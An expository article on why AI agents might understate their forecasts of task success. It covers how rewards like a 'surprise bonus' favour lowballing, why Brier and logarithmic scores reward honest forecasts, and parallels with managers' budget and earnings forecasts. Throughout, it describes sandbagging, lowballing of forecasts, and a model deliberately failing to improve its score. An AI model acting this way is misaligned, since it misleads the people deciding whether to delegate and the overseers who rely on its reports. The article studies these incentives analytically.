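# Incentives for AI agents to understate their chances of success

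## What is an AI agent's self-forecast, and what counts as lowballing it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. It uses tools and acts on its surroundings in ways such as creating files, taking actions on the web and handing parts of the job to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this definition. Most current agents run on large language models, and developers improve many of these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. This training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, whether or not the developer intended it.

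A self-forecast is an agent's stated probability that it will succeed at a task or, for a batch of tasks, its stated expected output ("seven of these ten"). Suppose a coding agent believes it has a 70% chance of fixing a bug. Before it starts, it may state 70%, 40%, or 95%, and its choice may affect both what other people do next and the agent's reward. If its developers judge it by whether it beats its own forecast, a forecast of 40% is easier to beat than one of 70%. Lowballing is stating a self-forecast below what the agent believes because the lower forecast benefits it.

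### Before, during and after the task

An agent can forecast its success at any point in a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) gives the example of a software engineer with a broken authentication service. Before she delegates the repair, an agent puts the chance of success at 72%. A second agent, watching the work in progress, puts it at 78%. A third reviews the finished patch and says 92%, and a fourth, told to look for bugs in the patch, says 85%. The patch then fails. In the paper's experiments, the forecaster and the worker were separate copies of the same model, so the "self" in these forecasts is the model, not a particular run of it. The agent that forecast in advance could read the code but not change or run it, because it might otherwise have started on a fix and judged that fix instead of the task.

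*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasts made before the work from those made after it. A forecast made beforehand estimates how often the model would solve the problem across all the attempts it might make, while one made afterwards estimates whether a particular answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it. Checking a 70% forecast made in advance therefore means having the agent attempt the problem many times from scratch and counting its successes, whereas a forecast made afterwards can be checked against only one outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) collects a forecast at every step and compares each one with the final result of the task. It does not score forecasts against the correctness of each step, because a long task has many valid routes and there is often no right answer about whether a single step was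 correct.

It can be difficult to get a model to forecast its success before it has attempted the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) wanted models to predict their success on short Python exercises. A model that reasons privately before it replies can solve the whole exercise in that reasoning and then present the result as a prediction, so they set the reasoning allowance to zero for those tests.

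### What people use the forecasts for

The most obvious use is deciding whether to delegate at all. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an engineer who can either do a task herself, at a cost in effort *e*, or pay an agent a smaller fee *c* and risk failure. If success is worth *r* to her, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above

1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

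Suppose the bug fix is worth 10, her own effort costs 5 and the agent charges 1. The threshold is then 60%. An agent that honestly states 70% gets the job. If it states 40% and she believes it, she does the work herself and nets 5, instead of the 6 she would have netted on average by delegating.

Exaggerating a 70% chance of success to 95% is probably harmful even when either forecast would get the agent the job, because the forecast also affects how carefully people check the work. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which a worker's benefit from checking is proportional to the chance that the AI made a mistake. A worker who believes the 95% expects one failure in twenty instead of six, and will rationally check less. In the same model, a small change in the AI's ability can flip the worker's best choice from doing everything by hand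 to delegating everything. This suggests that near such a point, misstating a forecast by a few percentage points could change whether the worker delegates.

Once the work is under way, a forecast of failure can justify stopping the run, calling a human or changing the strategy before the agent uses more time and computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) lists these uses, along with choosing which model to assign and how much computation to allocate. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that after the work, a team could send the patches with low forecasts to human reviewers and accept the rest automatically. All of these uses involve a trade-off that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes for agents that can pause to ask the user a question. An agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that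 makes it useful, while one that never asks may misread what the user wanted. If the decision to pause depends on a self-forecast, a lowballing agent will interrupt people unnecessarily.

### Four explanations for a low number

Suppose the agent says it has a 40% chance of fixing the bug. It may be lowballing, or it may be underconfident and sincerely believe its chances are lower than they are. It might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability, and giving a forecast that reflects the performance it plans. Or it may have already failed to fix several similar bugs and reasonably concluded that its chances are low.

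| | What the agent believes its chance is | What it states | How often it succeeds at such bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowballing | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Underconfidence | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Sandbagging, with a matching forecast | 70% if it tries | 40% | 40% |
| Honest caution after past failures | 40%, down from 70% | 40% | about 40% |

An outside observer sees only the last two columns, the forecasts and the results. In those columns, lowballing looks the same as underconfidence, and sandbagging looks the same as honest caution. The cases differ only in what the agent believes, which the observer can't see. The sandbagging agent looks honest because it forecasts 40% and delivers 40%. If it had forecast 70% and then held back, it would have looked overconfident.

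Honest caution is the easiest of the four to mistake for something worse, because the agent's forecasts fall over time and it starts turning work down. Barkan and colleagues produced this behaviour deliberately by offering models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, and the models could see the record of earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, accepted far too many at first. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, the share a perfect forecaster would accept, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and roughly broke even. Sonnet's stated chances of success also fell, though less than its acceptance rate. They had been too high, so the drop made them more accurate.

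Some writers use "sandbagging" more broadly than the table does. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), for example, applies it to any strategic underrepresentation of one's abilities, which seems to include low forecasts as well as deliberately poor performance. It is useful to separate the two because an agent that lowballs and then does its best will produce results that show the forecast was too low, while one that underperforms on purpose leaves no reliable results to check the forecast against. The experiments in *Lessons from a Chimp* concern deliberate underperformance. In one, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right, and it did worse than it had without the warning. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes statistical tests for distinguishing such behaviour from incompetence, using only what the agent does.

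A language model may not have any belief about its chances beyond the number it states. Barkan and colleagues note that a model's self-reported confidence may not match the "true confidence" that guides its decisions. They found that the stated numbers strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted, and that its choices were roughly rational given those numbers. This suggests defining an agent's belief as the probability that best explains what it goes on to do. An agent that states 40% but keeps taking bets that only make sense at 70% would then be a good candidate for lowballing. In one of their experiments, Arghal and colleagues avoid having to infer the belief by telling the model its true probability of success, so that any gap between that and its report comes from the incentives.

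### Calibration and ranking, on ten bugs

Judging forecasts takes more than one measure. Forecasts are calibrated when they agree with success rates: of the tasks an agent puts at 70%, about 70% succeed. A cruder measure is calibration bias, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, define as the success rate minus the average stated confidence. It is positive when forecasts are too low and negative when they are too high. (Kaddour and colleagues subtract the other way round and call the result overconfidence, so the signs flip between papers.)

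Discrimination is a separate property, the extent to which successful tasks got higher forecasts than failed ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Now let an agent attempt ten bugs and fix seven of them. Here are four sets of forecasts it might have made.

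| Forecasts | Average | Calibration bias | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five bugs (it fixes four), 60% on the other five (it fixes three) | 70% | 0 | 0.62 |
| The same, with 30 points taken off: 50% and 30% | 40% | +0.30 | 0.62 |
| 61% on the seven it fixes, 91% on the three it doesn't | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The agent that states 70% every time is well calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose which bugs to give it. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model can look calibrated by always stating its average accuracy. The 80/60 forecasts are also calibrated, and they carry some information. Pairing each of the seven successes with each of the three failures gives 21 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in eight pairs, the failure does in three, and the other ten are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 13 out of 21, or 0.62.

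Subtracting 30 points from every forecast doesn't change the AUROC, because the bugs stay in the same order. So no measure of ranking can detect an agent that lowballs by the same amount everywhere. Calibration bias reveals the gap but not the reason for it, since underconfidence would also produce +0.30. In the bottom row, the forecasts are far too high for some bugs and far too low for others, so the errors cancel out in the calibration bias. Researchers therefore often report expected calibration error as well, which groups similar forecasts, takes the gap between forecast and success rate in each group, and averages the sizes of the gaps so that they can't cancel. It is about 0.55 for the bottom row and zero for the top two.

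Agents are overconfident in most published measurements, so real examples of a positive bias, where agents succeed more often than they forecast, are scarce. Kaddour and colleagues report one in Claude Opus 4.5. Three quarters of the way through a set of coding tasks, its forecasts averaged 17%, but it went on to succeed at 27%. Its calibration bias was +0.10, and its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The set-up didn't reward low forecasts, so underconfidence is a much more likely explanation than lowballing.

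### A target, a scored statement, a gate

What the agent gains by misstating its forecast depends on how the forecast is used. If the forecast is a target to beat, the agent with a 70% chance is better off having stated 40%. If the forecast is scored for accuracy after the result is known, the agent does best by stating 70%, provided the score is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. However, Tan and colleagues show that some rewards for accurate confidence also give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and state a low confidence. If the forecast decides who gets the task, the agent mainly has an incentive to overstate its chances, towards 95%, because an agent that sounds doubtful loses the work. Arghal and colleagues identify an opposing incentive in this case. The user only sees the outcomes of tasks she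 delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can keep the failure off its record by talking her out of delegating. A forecast can also have two of these uses at once. If the engineer delegates at anything above 60% and then rewards the agent for beating its forecast, an agent that believes its chance is 70% has an incentive to state 61%.

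## Which ways of scoring a forecast reward a low one, and which reward an honest one?

Take the coding agent that believes it has a 70% chance of fixing a bug, and assume for now that it will do its best whatever it forecasts. Its chance of success, *p*, is then fixed, and all it can choose is the forecast it states, *q*. Let *y* be the outcome, 1 if the agent fixes the bug and 0 if it doesn't. If a reward depends only on *q* and *y*, it has an average value for each possible forecast, and the agent has an incentive to state whichever forecast has the highest average. (Here *p* is what the agent believes. No reward of this kind can make an agent state something it doesn't know.)

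### Rewards that favour a wrong forecast

The simplest way to reward an agent for beating its forecast is a surprise bonus, which pays the outcome minus the forecast, *y* − *q*. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, so the expected bonus is

*p* − *q*.

If an agent's bonus is the outcome (1 if it fixes the bug, 0 if it doesn't) minus its forecast *q*, an agent with a 70% chance of success earns nothing on average by forecasting honestly. It earns 0.30 by forecasting 40% and 0.70 by forecasting 0%. The best forecast is zero whatever the chance of success *p* is, and the agent doesn't need to know *p*, because lowering the forecast by ten points adds 0.1 to the bonus whether or not it fixes the bug. An agent with a 20% chance and one with a 90% chance would both forecast 0%, so their forecasts wouldn't help an engineer choose between them. Removing the penalty for failure changes the expected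 bonus to *p*(1 − *q*), but the best forecast is still zero.

An obvious repair is to penalise errors in both directions. Suppose the agent loses the absolute error, |*y* − *q*|. That is 1 − *q* when it succeeds and *q* when it fails, so its expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*q*.

The average loss is a straight line in *q*, so a lowest point is always at 0% or 100%. The best forecast is 100% when *p* is above one half and 0% when it is below. At exactly one half, every forecast gives the same average loss. The agent with the 70% chance would lose 0.42 on average by honestly forecasting 70%, but only 0.30 by forecasting 100%. On a harder bug, with a 30% chance, it would forecast 0%. Absolute error therefore encourages understatement on hard tasks and exaggeration on easy ones, and the forecast shows only whether the agent thinks it is more likely to succeed than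 fail.

This mistake is easy to make. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) discuss a close relative of absolute error called the linear score, which gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability (or probability density) it assigned to what happened. They point out that this doesn't reward honest forecasts, "despite its intuitive appeal". Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 reward for language models that penalises the absolute difference between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and note that it doesn't necessarily give the model an incentive to be calibrated. Smoothing may help, though, because the best forecast under absolute error is the median of whatever it is compared with. The median of a single outcome is 0 or 1, but the median success rate over ten attempts at the 70% bug is 70%.

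Since most published measurements find agents overconfident, a developer might want to punish overprediction more than underprediction. On a single task, any failure means that the forecast was too high (unless it was zero), and any success means that it was too low (unless it was 100%). So the developer could charge the squared error (1 − *q*)² after a success and *w* times the squared error, *wq*², after a failure. The expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)² + *w*(1 − *p*)*q*², and setting its slope to zero gives the best forecast:

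*q* = *p* / (*p* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.7 and *w* = 3, that is 0.7/1.6, or about 44%. The formula divides the agent's odds of success by *w*, so odds of 7 to 3 become 7 to 9. A belief of 90% becomes a forecast of 75%, and 50% becomes 25%. A developer who knows *w*, and is confident that the agent has adapted to it, can recover the 70% by multiplying the forecast's odds by three. But an engineer who believes the 44% forecast, and delegates only when the chance of success is above 60%, will do the work herself.

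### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores work

The standard solution came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned that forecasters were "playing the system". He observed that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to work out what the weather will do. His proposal was to have forecasters state probabilities and to score them by squared error, with successes and failures weighted equally. For a single task the loss is (*y* − *q*)², now known as the Brier score, and its expected value is

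*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the expected loss from not knowing how the task will turn out. It doesn't depend on the forecast, and for the 70% bug it is 0.21. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the added loss from misstating the forecast, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. Stating 40% adds 0.3² = 0.09, for a total expected loss of 0.30.

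Brier's example agrees with this formula. He added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. It rained on three of his ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would have scored 0.42, which is twice 0.21, by stating 30% every time, and 0.44 by stating 20%. The extra 0.02 is twice 0.1².

The honest agent scores better only on average. If the bug is too hard, the agent that stated 40% loses 0.16, while the honest agent loses 0.49. The lowballing agent therefore gets the better score on three bugs in ten, so one or two results are weak evidence of which agent was honest.

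The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, charges −ln *q* after a success and −ln(1 − *q*) after a failure. Its expected loss is

−*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope with respect to *q* is −*p*/*q* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*. Since the loss curves upwards everywhere, this is the minimum. Subtracting the honest agent's expected loss leaves the price of misstating:

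*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Information theorists call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a forecast of 40% when the true chance is 70%, it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms).

The table below shows the expected result of five forecasts for the 70% bug. The agent does better when the surprise bonus is higher and the losses are lower.

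| Reward or loss | 0% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 100% | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise bonus | +0.70 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0% |
| Absolute error | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Squared error, tripled after failures | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 44% |
| Brier score | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 70% |
| Logarithmic score | infinite | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.93 | infinite | 70% |

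The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward an honest forecast most on average, but they rank wrong forecasts differently. If an agent's true chance of success is 70%, forecasts of 40% and 100% receive the same Brier penalty on average, because that penalty depends only on the distance from the truth. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 100% risks an infinite penalty. The Brier score also penalises a forecast of 40% more than one of 95%, while the logarithmic score does the reverse. A developer comparing two imperfect agents could therefore get a different winner by switching scores. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives a real example, in which the two scores rank a pair of competing forecasts in opposite orders.

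Many other scores are proper too. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, meaning that every forecast other than the true belief does worse on average, whereas under a score that is merely proper, another forecast may do equally well. In 1956, John McCarthy characterised proper scores for events with finitely many outcomes, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy seem to have coined the term "proper" in 1968. In 1971, Leonard Savage made these scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and during the 1970s they became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Gneiting and Raftery later made Savage's result rigorous in a report that became a widely cited journal article in 2007.

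Savage's result shows how to build a proper score for forecasts of success or failure from any curve above the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upwards like a bowl. When the agent states *q*, its score comes from the straight line that touches the curve at *q*. The score is the line's height at 1 if the agent succeeds and its height at 0 if it fails. An agent whose true chance is *p* can then expect a score equal to the line's height at *p*. The curve never drops below any of these lines, so the highest score the agent can expect is the curve's height at *p*, which it gets by stating *p*. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score comes from a curve of this kind. The curve for the Brier score is −*q*(1 − *q*). At 70% its height is −0.21, while the line that touches it at 40% has a height of −0.30, so an agent with a 70% chance of success again loses 0.09 on average by stating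 40%.

### What a small bonus for beating the forecast does

A developer might like the honesty of a Brier score and still want to encourage agents to exceed expectations. Suppose the developer pays both rewards at once, with a weight λ on the surprise bonus:

−(*y* − *q*)² + λ(*y* − *q*).

What follows is an original calculation, not a result from the literature, though it needs only the two expected values above. The expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² + λ(*p* − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q* is −2(*q* − *p*) − λ, which is zero at

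*q* = *p* − λ/2.

When a Brier score is combined with a bonus for forecasting low, the best forecast is the true chance of success minus half the bonus's weight, or zero if that is negative. For a bug the agent has a 70% chance of fixing, a weight of 0.1 lowers the best forecast to 65%, and a weight of 0.6 lowers it to 40%. Any positive weight rewards some understatement, because the bonus grows in direct proportion to the understatement, while the Brier penalty grows with its square and is therefore smaller than the bonus when the understatement is small enough. Understating by one point, for example, adds only 0.0001 to the expected penalty.

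A small bonus, however, causes only a small distortion. With a weight of 0.02, the agent would understate its chances by one percentage point, which would rarely matter in practice. An agent that responded perfectly to this reward would take the same amount, λ/2, off every forecast, except those that reach zero. A developer who knew the weight could therefore add λ/2 back, though it's much less clear that a real agent would respond this neatly.

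Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score doesn't remove the incentive to understate. The best forecast then satisfies *p* − *q* = λ*q*(1 − *q*), so a weight of λ = 0.6 lowers the 70% forecast to about 55%. The understatement is smaller for forecasts near 0% or 100%, where the logarithmic score penalizes an error of a given size most.

The developer can remove the problem by measuring the surprise against something other than the agent's own forecast. For example, it could add λ(*y* − *b*) to the agent's score, where *b* is the success rate of last year's model or a forecast by someone else. Nothing the agent states affects this term, so its best forecast is still *p*. Gneiting and Raftery state the general principle that a proper score stays proper when you add a term that depends only on the outcome.

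Dividing a score, like adding to it, can give forecasters a reason to be dishonest. Average scores depend on how hard the tasks were, so meteorologists often use a "skill score", which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Someone comparing agents on different sets of bugs might reasonably do the same. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For skill scores based on the Brier score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

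### A forecast as a set of bets

The algebra shows that the Brier score works, but a different way of looking at it makes the reason more intuitive. It starts from a proposal for grading language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest telling a model to answer a question only if it is more than *t* confident, for some stated threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

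*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer costs 1 point, and an agent with a 70% chance should go ahead, since it expects to gain 0.4. At 75% a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the same agent should decline, since it expects to lose 0.2. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also describe an equivalent version that charges nothing for errors and pays *t* for abstaining, so that abstaining might earn 75% credit.

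Ordinary benchmarks correspond to a threshold of zero because they score a wrong answer the same as an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the 2025 paper used this kind of grading, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. A model graded this way should always guess. If it also has to state a forecast, the forecast doesn't affect its reward, so it has no incentive either to understate its chances or to be honest about them.

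Each threshold amounts to a bet that the agent can accept or decline. Suppose the agent states a single forecast *q*, and the developer accepts on its behalf every bet with a threshold below *q* and declines the rest. If the agent knew there would be only one bet, at 50%, then 51% and 99% would be equally good forecasts. With bets at every threshold, the exact forecast matters. An agent that believes its chance of success is 70% but states 40% misses all the bets between 40% and 70%, which were all in its favour. If it states 95% instead, it also takes the bets between 70% and 95%, and loses money on average on each of them. It gets all the good bets and none of the bad ones only if it states 70%.

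Tan and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight on the bet at threshold *t* (a different *w* from the penalty above). An agent that states *q* receives

∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) d*t* if it succeeds, and −∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*)·*t*/(1 − *t*) d*t* if it fails.

They prove that the resulting score is proper for any continuous weighting that is never negative and has a finite total up to each forecast. It is strictly proper if the weight is positive everywhere.

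With the weighting 2(1 − *t*), the agent receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a success and −*q*² for a failure, which is one point for succeeding, minus the Brier loss. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward to train a language model. The expected profit on the bet at threshold *t* is now 2(*p* − *t*). For an agent with a 70% chance, the profit falls in a straight line from 0.6 on the bet at 40% to zero on the bet at 70%. The profit it misses by stating 40% is therefore the area of a triangle with a base of 0.3 and a height of 0.6, which is 0.09. Under the Brier score, the expected reward that an agent loses by lowballing is exactly the expected profit from the bets it passed up.

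Other weightings produce other scores. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescale the bets so that none wins or loses more than 1. They find that weighting all thresholds equally then gives the Brier-type reward, while weighting each threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) gives a logarithmic one. These weights grow without limit near 0% and 100%, which is why the logarithmic score penalizes false certainty so heavily. They cut off the extremes to keep the reward finite. Before they turned to averaging, they had tried stating a randomly chosen threshold in each training question, but the model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold.

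This approach also offers a better way to penalize overconfidence than tripling the penalty for failures. If every one of Kalai and colleagues' original bets has the same weight, the agent receives *q* for a success and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a failure. An honest forecast still earns the highest average score. But for the 70% bug, overstating by 20 points lowers the average score by about 0.13, while understating by 20 points lowers it by only 0.05. Tan and colleagues say that a score like this has an underconfidence bias. An agent that finds the best forecast exactly will state 70%, but if training only gets it close, its errors would probably be mostly on the low side. A developer worried about lowballing might prefer a score that penalizes understating more than overstating, and Tan and colleagues construct some of those too.

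The bets can be real. An engineer who delegates when the forecast is above 60% is in effect accepting or declining a bet, and other users will have other thresholds. The philosopher Levinstein uses a theorem of Mark Schervish's to show that if you value a belief by averaging over the good and bad decisions it might lead you to make, the resulting measure is a proper scoring rule. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) makes a similar point, that any decision problem generates one. This suggests choosing the weights to match the decisions people will use the forecasts for. But matching them too closely is risky. A score with all its weight at 60% is proper but not strictly proper, so an agent would have no reason to prefer an honest 70% to 61% or 99%.

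The bets also explain what was wrong with the earlier rewards. Raising a forecast by one point is a small bet, since it changes what the agent will receive if it succeeds and if it fails. An honest forecast earns the highest expected reward only if the bet at each forecast breaks even for an agent with exactly that chance of success. Under the surprise bonus, raising the forecast lowers the reward whether the agent succeeds or fails, so no agent would do it. Under absolute error, every bet is at even odds, so an agent takes all of them if its chance is 51% and none if it is 49%. When failures count triple, the bet at 44% breaks even only for an agent whose chance is 70%. Adding a surprise bonus to the Brier score lowers the return on every bet by λ, so the agent stops raising its forecast λ/2 below its true chance.

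### What the guarantee assumes

A proper score makes an honest forecast the agent's best choice only under certain conditions, the most basic being that someone observes the outcome. In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash study forecasts of what would happen under each of several possible decisions, when only the result of the chosen one becomes known. Delegation is one such case. If the agent states 40% and the engineer fixes the bug herself, nobody finds out whether the agent would have succeeded, so its forecast can't be scored.

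The scored outcome also has to be the one that people care about. Suppose that a test suite passes every correct patch and one in five broken ones. If an agent has a 70% chance of producing a correct fix, its chance of passing the tests is 76%, and a proper score based on the tests rewards it for stating 76%. That is an honest forecast of passing the tests, but it overstates the chance that the fix is correct.

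The calculations above assume that the agent cares only about its average reward. A risk-averse agent would accept a lower average score to avoid a very bad one, and under the Brier score it would do this by moving its forecasts towards 50%. It would understate its chances on the 70% bug and overstate them on a 30% bug. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* examines a related case, an agent that gives some probabilities more or less weight than they deserve when it makes decisions. Such an agent misreports its belief even under a proper score, although someone who knows how it distorts probabilities can work out what it believes. Risk aversion is probably a smaller concern for models trained by reinforcement learning, which usually aims to maximise average reward, but a trained model may not have fully learned to do so.

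An agent may have to choose its forecast from a fixed list of numbers, so it cannot always state exactly what it believes. A score can still reward honesty in this case. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a version of the Brier score for language models favours the available number closest to the true chance of success, so a model with a chance of 0.667 does best by stating 67%.

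A more demanding condition is that the agent has no other stake in what it states. It can have a stake in the outcome. A large reward for fixing the bug doesn't change the best forecast, provided that the agent gets the same reward whatever it said beforehand. But anything that depends on the forecast itself, such as the surprise bonus or the chance of being given the task, can give the agent a reason to misstate its chances. Proper scores penalize small misstatements only slightly. If an agent believes that its chance is 55% and needs to state just over 60% to get the job, exaggerating worsens its expected Brier score by only about 0.0025.

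So far we have treated the agent's chance of success, *p*, as fixed, but the agent may be able to change it. An honest agent's expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the agent is certain to succeed and when it is certain to fail. If the Brier score is the only reward, an agent that is unsure it will succeed can therefore improve its expected score by predicting failure and then failing on purpose.

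## Do people lowball when they are judged against their own targets?

The calculations above show which forecast would earn an agent the most, but not whether a real forecaster would find and use it. Companies have long rewarded people for beating targets they helped to set, so human behaviour offers some evidence. Managers do lowball, usually by modest amounts, and many admit it when researchers ask. The evidence that senior managers also hold back their performance to keep future targets low is much weaker.

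### Company budgets

In *Paying People to Lie*, Jensen (2003) follows one company through its annual budget round. In early June, each division head prepares a profit forecast, aiming for a figure that the division will very probably reach but that isn't so low it infuriates the chief executive. Together, the forecasts fall well short of the profit top management wants, which it has calculated from Wall Street's estimates. The two sides then argue over the gap, and the division heads who negotiate better are left with a smaller share of it. In September, the business units present their plans and concentrate on why they might fall short. The more convincing a unit is, the more likely top management is to lower its target.

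The pay formula gives managers a reason to forecast low. In the typical scheme Jensen describes, a manager's bonus starts at about 80% of the target, grows with performance, and stops growing at about 120%. A manager who expects to make a profit of 90 would get a fairly small bonus if the target were 100. If the target were 75, the same profit would earn the maximum. Superiors know the forecasts are too low, so they exaggerate what their subordinates can do, and then nobody has a reason to give an accurate figure. Jensen believes almost nobody involved thinks of this as lying.

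Low forecasts do damage when someone believes them. In one of Jensen's cases, a sales vice-president at a large beverage company predicted much less demand for the coming quarter than he expected, so that he could easily exceed the figure, and insisted that it was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during the holiday season. An engineer makes the same kind of mistake if she believes a coding agent's understated 40% chance of success and does the work herself.

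Jensen proposes keeping budgets for planning but paying managers for performance alone, along a straight line that doesn't move with the target. The surprise bonus is also a straight line, but it shifts down as the forecast goes up, so it still rewards low forecasts. The next section covers other pay formulas, which keep the target in the bonus but make padding it costly.

His evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and he says he knows of no good estimate of the total cost. His best figure comes from the sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded his own and his co-workers' output. Roy estimated that productivity would rise by between 33% and 150% if the workers stopped holding back. That figure measures lost output under a capped pay scheme, not losses from low forecasts, and it comes from a single mid-twentieth-century shop.

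Jensen's paper cites work by Schweitzer and colleagues suggesting that the satisfaction of meeting a goal is enough to make people game it, even without a bonus. Some bosses also punish low forecasts, which gives managers an incentive to overstate rather than lowball. The paper gives the example of Nina Aversano, who ran North American sales at the telecoms company Lucent. She claimed in a lawsuit that the chief executive forced her to retire after she warned him that his growth projections were too high.

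### Earnings forecasts

The data on listed companies are much better, because databases record both forecasts and results. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast each company's earnings per share, and the share price tends to rise when the company beats the forecast and fall when it doesn't. The analysts set this target, but managers can influence it by issuing guidance, meaning public statements about what they expect to earn.

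Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, used data from 1984 to 2001 to track how analysts' forecasts changed as results announcements approached. In every period the first forecasts were too high, and analysts then lowered them. Until the early 1990s the typical final forecast was still too high, or at best about right. From 1992–94 onwards it was slightly too low, and the typical company beat it by one cent a share.

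The timing fits a change in managers' incentives. Stock options became a much larger part of executives' pay, and in May 1991 US regulators changed a rule that had required insiders to hold shares for six months after exercising an option. Managers could now exercise their options and sell the shares straight after a good announcement. For an average company, the final forecast was too low in 66% of cases when insiders then sold more shares than they bought, and in 54% of cases when they didn't. Insiders might simply sell after news that really was unexpectedly good, so Richardson and colleagues also measured how often forecasts switched from too high to too low before the announcement. This happened in 27% of cases with insider selling and 21% without it. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is very large, and the researchers did not observe what managers said to analysts.

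Explicit guidance is more direct evidence. Rees and Twedt (2010), in *The stock price effects from downward earnings guidance versus beating analysts' forecasts*, collected 8,635 cases from 1993 to 2006 in which a company issued quarterly guidance. They matched each one with a company of similar size in the same industry that gave no guidance and whose earnings differed from the first forecasts by a similar amount. The companies that gave guidance met or beat expectations 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the others.

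That gap doesn't prove lowballing, because honest guidance would also bring forecasts closer to the truth and prevent some misses. The direction of the remaining errors is a better clue. When companies guided downwards, 53% then beat their own guidance, 22% matched it and about 25% fell short. If the guidance had been honest, one would expect about as many companies to beat it as to fall short.

It isn't clear that this strategy benefits the company. Rees and Twedt found that downward guidance reduced the share price return over the quarter by about 9.3%, after adjusting for how good or bad the earnings were. This was significantly more than companies gained from beating the forecast afterwards. An earlier study by Tucker argued that companies that warn investors tend to have other bad news too, which would explain the penalty, but the penalty remained when Rees and Twedt tried to correct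 for this. On average, companies with disappointing earnings seem to have done better by not warning investors.

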